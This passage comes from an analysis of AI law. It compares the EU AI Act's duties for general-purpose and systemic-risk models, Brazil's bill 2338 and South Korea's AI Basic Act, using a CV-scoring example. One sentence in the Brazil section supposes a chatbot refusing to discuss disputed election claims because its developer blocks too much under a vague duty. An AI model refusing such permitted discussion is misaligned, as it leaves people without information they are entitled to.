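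The second of these duties matters most for the CV scorer. The information must give the employer a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable it to comply with its own duties under the Act. The Commission expects the information to cover acceptable uses, input and output formats, and where the training data came from. An employer preparing for December 2027 can already ask for this material. But the material will not show how the model treats CVs, because Article 53 doesn't require developers to test for any particular use and lets them protect trade secrets. Only the training summary has to be public, and it would not explain to the rejected applicant why she scored 31.

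Open-source developers have fewer obligations. If anyone may freely use, change and redistribute a model, and its parameters are public, the developer does not have to write either kind of documentation or appoint a representative. The reasoning is that people can examine the model themselves. But the parameters do not show what data it was trained on, so the copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

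The Commission reads "open source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users. Meta's licences for its Llama models have required a further licence above 700 million monthly users. A model also does not qualify if people must pay for access or hand over personal data that is used for anything other than keeping the model secure.

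| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for developers outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
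| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

### What "systemic risk" means

Under the Act, a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of some general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", through the products that other companies build on the model.

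The definition therefore covers both public safety and individual rights. *Recital 110* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives examples of each, from major accidents and disruption of critical sectors to harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also mentions chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

It is less certain that the definition would help job applicants. Suppose thousands of employers build CV scorers on one very capable model, and it marks down women with gaps in their careers. That bias affects a fundamental right and spreads at scale through other companies' products. However, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can have the same bias, so a developer could argue that biased scoring doesn't qualify. The recital, on the other hand, mentions discriminatory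 content and includes a model's fairness among the things that influence systemic risk. The article's wording favors the developer, but the recital makes it hard to believe that lawmakers meant to leave discrimination out altogether.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are difficult to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. By the same rule of thumb as before, a model with 100 billion parameters would pass that threshold with 17 trillion tokens of training data. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law after the July 2026 amendment, still gives the 10^25 figure.

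A developer goes through several steps:

1. Before the main training run, it estimates how much compute the model will use in total. Companies reserve computing capacity well ahead, so they can usually know this in advance.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25, it notifies the Commission within two weeks. It reports the figure to two significant digits, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it arrived at it. If the estimate is lower, it keeps counting, because later training of the same model adds to the total.
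3. With the notification it may argue that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument, after giving the developer a chance to respond to a draft rejection. The heavier duties apply in the meantime.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page contains the exception. In practice, the developer's best argument is that its model cannot match the leading models even though it used a great deal of compute. A developer may not argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and it counts the safeguards towards the developer's duty to reduce it. This seems right, since safeguards can fail, and anyone who stole the model's parameters could remove them.

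The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. This keeps the category small, but a developer could argue that a model no longer has high-impact capabilities once a competitor releases a better one, even if the model would give an amateur just as much help making a pathogen as before.

A compute threshold can also miss a dangerous model, so the Commission may designate one itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The first criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute. Others cover the model's capabilities, such as its autonomy and the tools it can operate, and how widely it is used.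 Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A widely used model could therefore be designated even if it took little compute to train.

A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

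### The heavier duties

Article 55 adds four duties for these models. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the wording of the first two. First, the developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. Second, the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model. Third, the developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Fourth, the developer must protect the model and the computers it runs on.

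These duties apply throughout a model's life, so testing once before launch is not enough. The Commission counts that life from the start of the main training run and treats later versions by the same developer as the same model.

Article 55's incident-reporting requirement covers more individual harms than its other requirements do. A "serious incident" includes one person's death or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the CV scorer unlawfully discriminated, that might qualify even if the bias was not a systemic risk. But the developer would first have to learn of the discrimination, and the employer has little reason to report it to them.

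### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves much open, including how much testing developers must do and how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives developers one way to answer these questions. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

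The safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory with such a model must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom in deciding which of these their model poses. The Code therefore gives public safety priority over rights, although the Act's definition of systemic risk gives them equal standing. As a result, developers with limited time will focus on the four named risks.

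The chapter has ten commitments, down from 16 in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory writes a framework that describes how it manages risk. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks, tests how serious they are, and compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk that it set in advance. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model. The company that wants to sell the product also decides what level of risk to accept, as with high-risk systems under Article 9, but here the AI Office receives the company's reasoning without having to ask for it.

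Commitment 8 concerns who inside the company is responsible for this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets it in detail. A developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give the people it assigns enough money, staff, information and computing power. Without computing time, for example, a safety team cannot run the tests that the rest of the chapter requires.

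About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Several small companies had left the list since April, and the Commission gave no reason. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, according to TechInformed, criticised the rest as "overreach". Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". No Chinese developer has signed, a considerable gap because Chinese companies make many of the strongest models that anyone can download.

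Meta and any other company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. They must show by other means that they do, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's point by point, and should expect more questions from the AI Office. Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer has met its duties, because only compliance with a formal European standard does so.

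The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies had signed the Code.

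### Does the chapter contradict a risk-based law?

Ebers argues that the EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models conflict with a risk-based approach. In his view, risk-based law should be technology-neutral, meaning that it regulates the risks of applications rather than the technology itself. A general-purpose model has no particular application. He also argues that no one can quantify a systemic risk by probability and severity, as with other risks under the Act, because its definition refers to effects on the market or on society as a whole. He adds that developers have no guidance on which risks are systemic.

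The complaint about guidance is partly out of date, because Ebers was writing in 2024 and the Code has since named four risks. His point about quantification is stronger, since nobody has good statistics on how often AI models help people to make weapons. But it applies almost as well to the high-risk tier, where providers must weigh risks to fundamental rights, which are no easier to quantify. The definition of systemic risk also begins with the words "a risk", and the Act defines "risk" for all its chapters in terms of probability and severity, so both still apply.

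The main reply to Ebers is that capability is itself a source of risk. According to Recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. A model that can plan a cyberattack is dangerous before any customer has chosen a use for it. EU law already treats some physical goods this way. It restricts the sale to the public of ammonium nitrate above a certain nitrogen content because people can make bombs from it, although most buyers want fertiliser.

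Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) offer a different argument for looking at the model in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*. They reason that a systemic-risk model might operate in all the situations that high-risk systems do, and in others, so a proper assessment must cover more of them. This supports having some duties at model level. It is less convincing as a reason to limit those duties to the most capable models, since a less capable general-purpose model can also be used in hiring, credit and medicine. The argument also gives Ebers's position a little support, because a developer will find it harder to assess every situation when there are more of them.

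Ebers is right that the systemic-risk category, strictly speaking, sorts models by hazard rather than by risk as the Act defines it, a point his critics tend to overlook. Safety specialists define a hazard as something's capacity to do harm, whereas a risk also depends on how likely the harm is once precautions are in place. Because the category is based on hazard, the Commission ignores a developer's safeguards when it classifies a model.

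The duties that follow from it, however, include risk assessment and management, which Ebers lists among the elements of risk-based regulation. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their particular model. Ebers complains that the high-risk tier, by contrast, defines in advance which uses are dangerous and leaves providers mainly to mitigate the risks. On that measure, the chapter on models is closer to his ideal than the tiers are. The chapter departs from the idea that only uses matter, but a law can still be risk-based when it regulates something other than uses.

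His objections to the 10^25 threshold are harder to answer. He argues that a model's risk also depends on its architecture, the quality of its training and the context of its use, and that models with less compute can be just as dangerous. The lobbying over Mistral and Aleph Alpha is a reason to doubt that anyone derived the number from evidence about danger, though it does not prove the number wrong. Training compute is also a less direct measure of danger than the nitrogen in a fertiliser, which is part of what makes it explode. Compute is only an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Under Recital 111, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and benchmarks of capability should supplement it.

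Until the Commission adopts such benchmarks, an efficient model can fall outside the duty to notify. Suppose a developer matches the best models in the world with 8 × 10^24 operations. Under Article 51 its model has high-impact capabilities, so all the heavier duties in Article 55 apply at once. But under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must notify the Commission only if it crosses the compute threshold or substantially modifies a model that already has such capabilities. This developer would not have to tell the Commission that the model exists, so the Commission would have to find it by other means.

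## Brazil's bill 2338, from a list of rights to a mixed text

Brazil does not yet have a general law on AI. Its main proposal, bill 2338, passed the Senate in December 2024 and has been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since March 2025. The bill began in May 2023 as a list of rights for anyone affected by an AI system, followed by risk tiers. By the time the Senate voted, the strongest of those rights applied only to high-risk systems, and the bill had new duties for developers of general-purpose and generative AI. Both versions are called bill 2338, so a description of one can be wrong about the other.

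### The May 2023 bill

A commission of jurists wrote the first draft for the Senate. It heard more than seventy specialists and delivered its report on 6 December 2022. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced the draft as a bill the following May. He described it as both risk-based and rights-based in his justification, which is available in unofficial English translation in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023).

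The rights come first, in Articles 5 to 12, and apply whatever a system's risk tier. People affected by an AI system have a right to information before they deal with it, an explanation of its decisions, a chance to contest those decisions, human involvement, equal treatment, and protection of their personal data.

Under these rights, the job applicant from the earlier example could find out in advance that software would score her CV, what part humans would play, and which kinds of personal data the software would use. If she asked for an explanation, the employer would have fifteen days, extendable once, to give her the criteria, the data and its source, and where appropriate the weight of each criterion. An employer using a language model would struggle to provide those weights, for the reason Wang and colleagues gave when discussing the New Mexico bill. She could also contest a score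 that came from a statistically unreliable method or that took too little account of her as an individual.

Even in this version, people could contest a decision and have a human review it only if the decision had relevant legal effects or significantly affected their interests. This threshold resembles the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, but without that article's limit to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Because the test depended on the decision's effect on the person, someone refused a loan or a flat could use these rights without first finding out whether the system was on a list.

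The 2023 bill listed fourteen high-risk uses and included a few bans. It required developers to determine each AI system's risk tier through a "preliminary assessment" before releasing it.

The bill mentioned general-purpose systems only once and didn't define them. Article 13 required their developers to include the intended purposes in this assessment. A company selling a model for every purpose could presumably list writing and translation and leave out hiring, so the bill had the same weakness as the EU's test of intended purpose. This is probably partly because the jurists finished their work just as general-purpose chatbots were becoming widely known.

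### The Senate splits the rights in two

A temporary Senate committee on AI rewrote the bill during 2024, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, responsible for drafting the new text. His report *Complementação de Voto*, dated 3 December 2024, set out nearly the final version. Article 5 of that version gives everyone three rights, whatever the system's risk: to know that they are dealing with AI, to privacy and data protection, and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. Article 6 gives the rights to an explanation, to contest decisions and to human review only to people affected by high-risk systems.

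| Subject | Bill of May 2023 | Senate text of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information, privacy, non-discrimination | Everyone affected | Everyone affected |
| Explanation | Everyone affected, within 15 days | High-risk systems only, within a "reasonable" time |
| Contest and human review | Anyone significantly affected | High-risk systems only |
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory for every system | Voluntary, except for general-purpose and generative systems |
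| Credit scoring | On the high-risk list | Not named on the list |
| General-purpose systems | One sentence, no definition | Definitions and a section of duties |
| Research and testing before release | Covered | Mostly excluded |

Gomes had made the main change a few days earlier. In another report also titled *Complementação de Voto*, dated 28 November, he explained that he had dropped "relevant legal effects" as the test for the stronger rights in order to tie them more closely to risk and give companies more legal certainty. The change does give companies more certainty, because an employer can check a list of uses much more easily than it can judge how seriously each decision affected each person. But people whose cases are not on the list lose the stronger rights, however badly a decision affects them.

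The job applicant keeps most of her rights, because the list includes recruitment and the screening of candidates. She would have more than under the EU AI Act, where Article 86 gives her only an explanation. But the Brazilian rights are weaker than they were in 2023. The explanation must respect trade secrets, and a regulator will set the deadlines. Under the first version, an employer could avoid human review only by proving that it was impossible. The Senate text lets an employer replace human oversight with other effective measures if the oversight would take disproportionate effort, and a company with 50,000 applicants would argue that it does.

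A person refused a loan loses more protection under the Senate's text, which dropped credit rating from the 2023 list of high-risk uses. Credit might still count as an essential private service, which is on the Senate's list, but regulators would have to decide that. Brazil's 2018 data-protection law, the LGPD, already lets people ask for a review of fully automated decisions, including those about their credit profile, but it does not guarantee that a human will do the review.

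Unlike the EU's Annex III, the Brazilian list is open: regulators can add new uses and are not limited to a fixed set of areas. Gomes defended this by arguing that a closed list would soon be outdated and would give an unfair advantage to companies with dangerous uses that were not listed. The open list largely answers Ebers's complaint about the EU's closed categories. But sector authorities can also decide that some systems within the listed uses are not high-risk, so a banking or health regulator could take away someone's right to an explanation without a vote in Congress.

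Gomes also turned the preliminary assessment from an obligation into "good practice" for most systems. A company that carries out the assessment may get a lower fine if it later breaks the law, and an authority can reclassify a system it thinks is in the wrong tier. But making the assessment voluntary seems a mistake, since the stronger rights now depend on the tier. The applicant may be unable to tell whether she has a right to an explanation, because nobody had to work out whether the system was high-risk before using it.

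Gomes presented these changes as a move away from what he called the EU's precautionary approach, towards more regulation after the event and much less before it. That approach suits the rights in Article 6, which people use after a decision, better than it suits preventive duties on model developers. The same text nevertheless added several such duties.

### Duties for general-purpose and generative AI

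The Senate text defines a general-purpose system as one based on a model trained on large-scale data that can do a wide variety of distinct tasks, including tasks it was not specifically trained for, and that others can build into their own products. It defines generative AI as a model specifically intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. Neither definition sets a threshold for training compute.

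These definitions do not separate models from systems as EU law does. The first describes a system and the second a model, so a company that sells only a bare language model through an API might argue that it has no general-purpose *system*. That argument would probably fail, because the heavier duties apply even when the developer supplies a standalone model, and another article mentions APIs.

It is less clear whether the duties cover an AI that only makes images. They apply to developers of "general-purpose and generative" systems, which could mean systems that are both or systems that are either. Gomes accepted an amendment to extend the duties on general-purpose systems to generative ones, which suggests that he meant either. If so, the Brazilian provisions can cover a narrow image generator that a law aimed only at general-purpose models would not cover.

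Article 29 requires the developer of such a system to document its development and carry out the preliminary assessment that is now voluntary for everyone else. The developer must identify the expected level of risk, including any systemic risk, and consider the uses it can *reasonably expect*. This is a clear improvement on the 2023 wording, because a company would struggle to deny expecting employers to use a popular language model for hiring.

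The text defines systemic risk as the potential negative effects of a general-purpose and generative system that have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. EU law defines the term more narrowly in one respect, requiring the risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Under the Brazilian text, a less advanced model can also pose a systemic risk if its effects on rights are serious enough.

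That difference matters for a widely used CV scorer that marks down women with career gaps. An EU developer could reply that much weaker models have the same bias. That reply would not help under the Brazilian text, where the only test is whether the system could significantly affect rights such as equality. The definition could also cover a model that helps someone make a weapon, since that threatens the right to life, but the text does not specifically require developers of these models to look for that danger.

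A definition based on effects is harder to apply before release than one based on training compute. Developers can estimate compute before they start training, but significant effects on rights depend on what customers later do. The text sets no figure for how many people must be affected or how badly. At least at first, the developer would decide whether its product belonged in the category with heavier duties. An authority may ask to see the assessment, but the section on general-purpose systems does not require the developer to submit it.

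A developer that does find systemic risk must meet the requirements of Article 30 before it releases the system commercially:

- describe the model, and write technical documents and instructions that other companies can understand;
- document the tests and analyses it carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, and the risks it could not remove;
- use only lawfully collected data, and publish a summary of the training data;
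- design the system to use less energy and fewer resources.

Most of what Article 30 requires is documentation. It does not require adversarial testing or protection of the model against theft, and it sets no limit on acceptable risk. A developer could record a serious remaining risk and still release the product without breaking any of the listed requirements, though a regulator might then intervene under its general powers. Open-source developers are not automatically exempt from Article 30, but the authorities may simplify or waive any of the duties in this section of the bill according to the risk and the state of the technology.

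Article 32 applies whether or not there is systemic risk. A developer that offers its system to other companies through an API must cooperate with them for as long as it provides the service, so that they can reduce risks and respect people's rights. An employer that needed to explain a score could use this duty to ask the model's developer for help. On 3 December, Gomes added that each developer owes this cooperation only "to the extent of its participation", a phrase whose meaning is open to dispute.

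Several senators proposed amendments to limit the general-purpose duties to high-risk systems, which would have tied the duties to particular uses again. Gomes rejected the amendments, arguing that the duties already applied only to systems with systemic risk. That is true of Article 30, but not of the assessment in Article 29 or the cooperation in Article 32.

The bill's section on prohibited uses bans autonomous weapons, predicting crime from someone's personality or past behaviour, and systems whose purpose is to help produce child sexual abuse material, among other things. Article 13 also requires every developer to take steps to stop people using its systems for any of the banned purposes. It makes no exception for developers of general-purpose models, so a company that never intended its model for such uses would still need some safeguards against them.

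(Article numbers here come from the text of 3 December. The committee then deleted Article 31, which did not affect Articles 29 and 30 but may have changed the numbers of later ones.)

### The duty removed on 5 December 2024

Article 31 of the 3 December text also required developers of generative AI, before releasing a system commercially, to identify, analyse and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, freedom of expression and access to information. Developers had to supply evidence of this if a regulator asked for it during a formal proceeding. Unlike Article 30, this duty applied to all developers of generative AI, with or without systemic risk, and required them to reduce the risks as well as document them.

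Opposition senator Marcos Rogério proposed deleting it in his amendment 153. The amendment would also have stopped regulators from classifying new uses as high-risk because of risks to information integrity, free expression, democracy and political pluralism. On 3 December, Gomes kept both provisions. He argued that information integrity was already an established concept at the United Nations, UNESCO and the G20.

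The committee was due to vote that day, but opposition and government members objected to two points in the report. Gomes gave them 48 hours to respond, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação da inteligência*. When the committee met again on 5 December, he removed both provisions. He told the committee that freedom of expression was a basic premise of any democratic society and that the bill could never be used to restrict it, according to the transcript of the meeting, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024).

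He also accepted another of Marcos Rogério's amendments, which Pulitzer Center's *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* reproduces. It leaves to separate legislation any rules on the circulation of online content that could affect free expression, including rules on using AI to moderate or recommend posts. His report of 3 December had already taken the AI systems of internet platforms off the high-risk list.

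The opposition reasonably objected to part of Article 31. A duty to reduce risks to "the integrity of information" requires a company to decide which statements are reliable, and a company facing fines would probably block too much. Its chatbot might refuse to discuss disputed claims about an election, for example. But this objection justified deleting only a few words. Deleting the whole article also removed a duty to look for discrimination and environmental damage, which doesn't threaten freedom of speech.

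A critic quoted by Brasil de Fato called the removal of Article 31 another watering-down of the text, but thought it might make little difference because information integrity remained among the law's founding principles. That seems too optimistic. A principle can help a court interpret a duty, but it doesn't oblige a developer to test anything before release. Article 17 still requires everyone who develops or uses AI to ensure that their systems are secure and respect people's rights, but leaves the details to later regulation. Without Article 31, the developer of an image generator must still assess its risks under Article 29, but the section on generative AI no longer expressly requires the developer to reduce them unless it finds systemic risk.

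### Research, testing and copyright

The Senate text does not apply to research, testing and development of AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. Other laws still apply during the excluded stages, including those on data protection, consumers, the environment and copyright. The 2023 bill had no such exclusion, and its general governance duties ran from a system's conception to its withdrawal.

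Gomes said he widened the exclusion to make clear that the bill mainly regulates the use and application of AI. Yet in the same report he rejected two amendments that would have removed design and development from the law's scope, because he thought covering every stage struck a necessary balance.

This exclusion may matter as much to a model developer as the duties do. Training and laboratory testing fall outside the bill until release, whereas the European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run. If someone stole a dangerous model from a laboratory in Brazil before release, the bill's AI-specific duties would probably not yet have applied to it. Article 30 narrows this gap somewhat, because a developer must have its test documents ready before commercial release and can only prepare them during development. But a developer that published a model for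 non-commercial use might argue that Article 30 did not apply, because the article mentions only commercial release, even though it also covers products under free licences.

The copyright provisions affect model developers most directly, because they apply without a finding of high or systemic risk. The 2023 bill was fairly generous to developers. It allowed research organisations, journalists, museums, archives and libraries to mine text and data for AI, and extended this to other analytical uses under conditions that protected copyright owners' economic interests. In his justification for the bill, Pacheco described data as a common good that should circulate for training.

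The Senate text is much stricter. Under Articles 62 to 65, a developer that uses protected works must publish a summary of them, and owners may forbid the use of their works in developing AI. The exception for data mining now covers only non-commercial work by bodies such as research institutions, museums, libraries and schools, and excludes institutes tied to companies that supply AI. Everyone else must pay the owners for using their works in data mining, training or development, though anyone may still mine works to detect copyright infringement. Owners may negotiate individually or through collective bodies, and the price should reflect the developer's size and how far the AI's output competes with the originals.

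Payment is due only to owners living in Brazil or in countries that give Brazilian owners equivalent protection. A company that trained on Brazilian newspapers would owe the publishers money, but might owe nothing for books whose owners live in a country without equivalent protection for Brazilians.

The exclusion for research and development leaves room to dispute these provisions. It covers the period before release, when training happens, and preserves *existing* copyright law during that period without mentioning the bill's new right to payment, so a developer could argue that it owes nothing new for training. Courts would probably reject this argument, because the copyright section expressly covers training and would achieve very little if the argument succeeded. A large developer would still have good reason to litigate the point.

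### From the Senate vote to December 2026

The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill, lists four opponents: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Other accounts differ, some calling the vote unanimous and others reporting a symbolic vote, without an individual count, in which three senators were opposed. The Senate adopted the committee's text after rewording one article, on the public database of high-risk systems, and rejected the amendments that senators had not withdrawn. It sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

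That May the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee and chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro as its rapporteur. Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança* noted that Ribeiro had previously handled Brazil's tax reform. Special committees generally have 40 plenary sessions to do their work, though the Chamber can extend this limit.

The government has also sent Congress a complementary bill on the regulator. The Senate text puts the data-protection authority in charge of coordinating AI regulation, but under the constitution only the president may propose laws that create or reorganise federal bodies. A court could therefore strike down those provisions because a senator proposed them. A bill from the government would avoid this problem.

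The Chamber missed planned votes in May 2026, and on 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. According to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, he said that Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and talks with the Senate were still under way. The Senate's agreement matters because any changes the Chamber makes go back to the Senate for a final decision.

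Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections. In the meantime, there was no general AI law, but companies had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI in the campaign.

While campaigning in August, Ribeiro again presented the subject as an economic opportunity, arguing that Brazil should take a leading role in the new digital economy and must not miss its chance, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). This suggests that he is unlikely to add many duties for developers, but it gives little indication of whether he would keep the payments to copyright owners or restore the wider right to an explanation.

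There was no sign of a Chamber vote on bill 2338 by early December 2026. On 3 December, the Chamber approved a separate technology bill, which now goes to the Senate. *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026) describes that bill as an attempt to increase competition and stop large platforms from favouring their own products. Headlines that week about Brazil regulating "big tech" refer to this separate bill.

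Some of the rights the Senate restricted could return through another bill. In June, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a proposal on the rights of AI consumers that includes human review of automated decisions, deletion of personal data and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). If both bills passed, Congress would have to decide whether a person refused a loan by software can demand a human review as a consumer, even if the system isn't high-risk under bill 2338.

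## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its three sets of duties

South Korea has had a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. Most of the Act promotes the AI industry, for example by supporting data centres, training data and small companies. The duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* sorts them into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, wider governance duties for high-impact AI, and safety duties for frontier models, which the government calls "high-performance" AI. Most of the detail is in an Enforcement Decree and in notices and guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT.

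| Track | What triggers it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 31) | The product generates content, or is high-impact | Tell users in advance; label generated output |
| High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) | Use in a listed area, with a significant effect on life, safety or fundamental rights | Check whether the system is high-impact; manage risks; plan how to explain results; supervise; keep records |
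| High-performance AI (Article 32) | At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, plus two further conditions | Assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life; respond to incidents; submit the results to the ministry |

The three sets of duties are triggered independently, so one product can be subject to two or all three. Suppose a vendor builds a CV-screening tool on a large language model, and the tool writes a short assessment of each applicant. The transparency duties apply because the tool generates text, and the high-impact duties apply because employers use it for recruitment. If the underlying model meets the conditions for high-performance AI, Article 32 also applies. Lee (2026) notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that high-performance and high-impact duties can overlap in this way.

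### Employers and lenders that only use AI

The Act puts its duties on two kinds of "AI business operators". The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) describes them as businesses that develop AI and provide it to others, and businesses that provide products or services using a developer's AI. Shin & Kim call the second kind "deployers", but Cooley, another law firm, warns that the Korean categories do not match the EU's.

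Under the Korean Act, unlike the EU's, a company that only receives an AI product or service is a "user", and users have no duties. An employer that buys a finished tool for screening job applicants therefore seems to have no duties under the Act. The vendor must tell users in advance that the tool relies on high-impact AI, but on this reading the user is the employer, so the applicant gets no notice.

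An employer or bank that builds its own tool might escape the duties too. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer who spoke at a Seoul seminar in November 2026, gave the example of a lender that screens applications with AI it developed itself. The lender could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so is neither kind of operator. Kang asked the government to rule this reading out, because borrowers who don't know about the AI cannot object to its results (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The decree makes the problem worse by exempting AI that a company uses solely for internal business from the notice and labelling duties. An employer could say that scoring CVs is internal business, since only its recruiters see the scores.

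Large companies have the opposite complaint. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the law, objecting among other things that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for outside customers (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). The objection is reasonable for software that summarises meetings, but an exemption for all in-house AI would also cover the lender's scoring model. It would make more sense to base any exemption on whom the output affects than on where the software runs.

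### Notices and labels

Article 31 requires operators to tell users in advance that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and to label what generative AI produces. A machine-readable watermark is enough for most output, but deepfakes need a label that people can clearly recognise. Operators need not give notice where the use of AI is obvious, for instance from the product's name.

The transparency rules are fairly simple, but they have caused more confusion than any others. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Two of the amendment bills described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) would change these rules. One would exempt minor editing such as colour correction. The other would have developers add the machine-readable mark and leave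 the visible label to the companies that build services on their models. The second bill's approach suits general-purpose models well, because a developer can watermark all of a model's output but cannot control what a customer's screen displays.

### What makes a system high-impact

The Act's list of high-impact areas includes recruitment, loan screening, healthcare, energy, transport and biometric analysis. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the list ends with student assessment in schools and any other area added by presidential decree. The government can therefore extend the list without going back to the legislature, much as Brazil's regulators could under bill 2338, but its first decree added no areas.

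Being on the list is not enough, because an operator must also consider how serious the risk is, based on how widely people use the system and how severely and how often it could affect their rights. The operator makes this assessment itself before providing the product and can ask the ministry to confirm it. Expert committees may advise the ministry, but courts would ultimately settle disputes, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

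Many cases remain unclear. Kang asked whether the credit category extends to setting insurance premiums or trading shares automatically, and whether the recruitment category covers other personnel decisions. Even recruitment is uncertain when a recruiter consults the AI's score but makes the final choice, because someone has to work out how much the score influenced the result. The word "solely" causes nearly the same difficulty in the GDPR. In September 2026 the ministry began revising its guideline to make the criteria more specific, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026).

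An operator with a high-impact system must run a risk management plan, protect users, assign people to supervise the AI, and keep records of these measures for five years. It must also post the main points of its plans on its website or at its premises, with the supervisors' names and contact details, though it may leave out trade secrets. These details would help an applicant who knew which vendor's tool had scored her.

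### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Article 32 applies only to AI that was trained using at least 10^26 FLOP in total, uses cutting-edge technology, and poses a risk of widespread and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the EU thresholds, a model trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about a trillion parameters to reach it. Crossing the threshold satisfies only one of the three conditions in Korea, whereas in the EU compute alone creates a presumption.

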